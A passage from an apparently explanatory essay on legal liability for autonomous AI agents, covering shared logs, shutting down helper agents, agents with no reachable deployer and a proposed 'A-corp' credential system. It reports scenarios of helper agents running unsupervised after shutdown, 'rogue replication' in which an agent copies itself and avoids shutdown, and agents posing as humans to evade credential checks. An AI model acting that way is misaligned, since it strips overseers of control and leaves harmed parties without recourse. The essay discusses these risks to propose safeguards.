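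This gap may matter less to the shop than to the firm. If the firm is liable, it has to pay the shop no matter which analyst was responsible. But the shop might need that analyst's evidence to prove negligence, and the firm can't correct or discipline someone it can't identify.

The problem is worse when several organisations are involved, because each has its own logs and nobody can combine them. Reid and colleagues propose shared identifiers and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each organisation would sign the record of its own agents' actions, which stops it from later offering a different version, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

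An agent can also keep working after its organisation believes it has stopped. If a supervising agent starts several helpers and the organisation shuts down only the supervisor, the helpers may continue with nobody watching them. Reid and colleagues suggest sending the shutdown order to every helper and giving each a time limit in case the order fails.

### Agents with no reachable deployer

Some developers are trying to run agents without depending on a single hosting company. Marino and Juels describe networks that spread the work across many independent computers and keep it in protected areas of their hardware, to let users trust an agent without trusting whoever runs the machines. But if such an agent causes harm, there may be no single company that can identify its deployer or switch it off.

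The deployer may have hidden their identity, died or lost interest in the agent. Or they may have given up the ability to stop it, as Tornado Cash's developers did with their pools. Giving up control wouldn't necessarily end their liability. A victim could argue that releasing an agent with money and no off switch was careless, but courts haven't settled the point, and the argument is useless if nobody can find the deployer.

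Reid and colleagues discuss a more extreme possibility that they call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids shutdown. They don't report a real case. The copies' actions would still be attributable to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even though nobody there would be supervising them. The organisation can reduce the risk by capping what the agent can spend and how many copies can run, or by using a less capable model, but it has to do so before it loses control.

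Counting agents doesn't show how many people are behind them. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals, an average of 88 agents per person.

An agent with no reachable deployer still needs somebody to supply its computing power. The hosting company in the server example can stop the attack by disconnecting the server, even if it doesn't know who rented it. This won't repay the shop, and the agent can rent another server elsewhere if it still has money.

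### Checking credentials before a sale

Arbel and colleagues want the law to use this dependence on suppliers. They propose the "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. An agent acting for it would present a digital certificate with each transaction, which the seller would check against a public register. As with a card payment, the seller wouldn't normally need to know who the principal was, but an investigator could find out.

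Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary use of certificates would be enough. The shop never chose to deal with the agent, so it had no chance to ask for a certificate. Dishonest agents may present false certificates, and some sellers want anonymous customers or would rather not know whom they serve. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to present credentials for economically significant actions and to require sellers to check them. A seller that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

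That penalty could help the shop even if nobody found the deployer, because the shop could sue the hosting company, which is identifiable and probably has some money. Hosting companies would have a strong reason to turn away unidentified agents, whatever currency they offered. But the penalty works only where courts can enforce it, and a deployer could look for a host in another country.

The proposal also works only if sellers can recognise agents, because Arbel and colleagues don't want to place new identity checks on people buying for themselves. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can force an agent to declare itself, and that agents increasingly defeat the tests websites use to recognise humans. An agent could therefore avoid the rule by posing as a human customer. A hosting company could prevent this by identifying every customer, but then people could no longer rent a server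 privately.

The credentials also need a trustworthy issuer. Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted issuer exists, although the technical standards do. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify agents that people run themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise this, but none has taken it on.

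A-corps could also expose the investment firm that wants to keep its purchases secret. Arbel and colleagues say that sellers don't need to know the principal's identity, but they also want owners to disclose themselves and to record changes of ownership publicly, as with real estate. If sellers could look up the owner, the firm would lose its privacy however it paid, so the register would need to hold owners' names in identity escrow, where only investigators could see them.

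A name would not guarantee compensation either. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested in it. If the A-corp behind the rented server had $60 left, the shop could collect only $60. To get more, the shop would have to show that the owners themselves were at fault, or persuade a court to make them pay because they had given the A-corp too little money for the risks it took.
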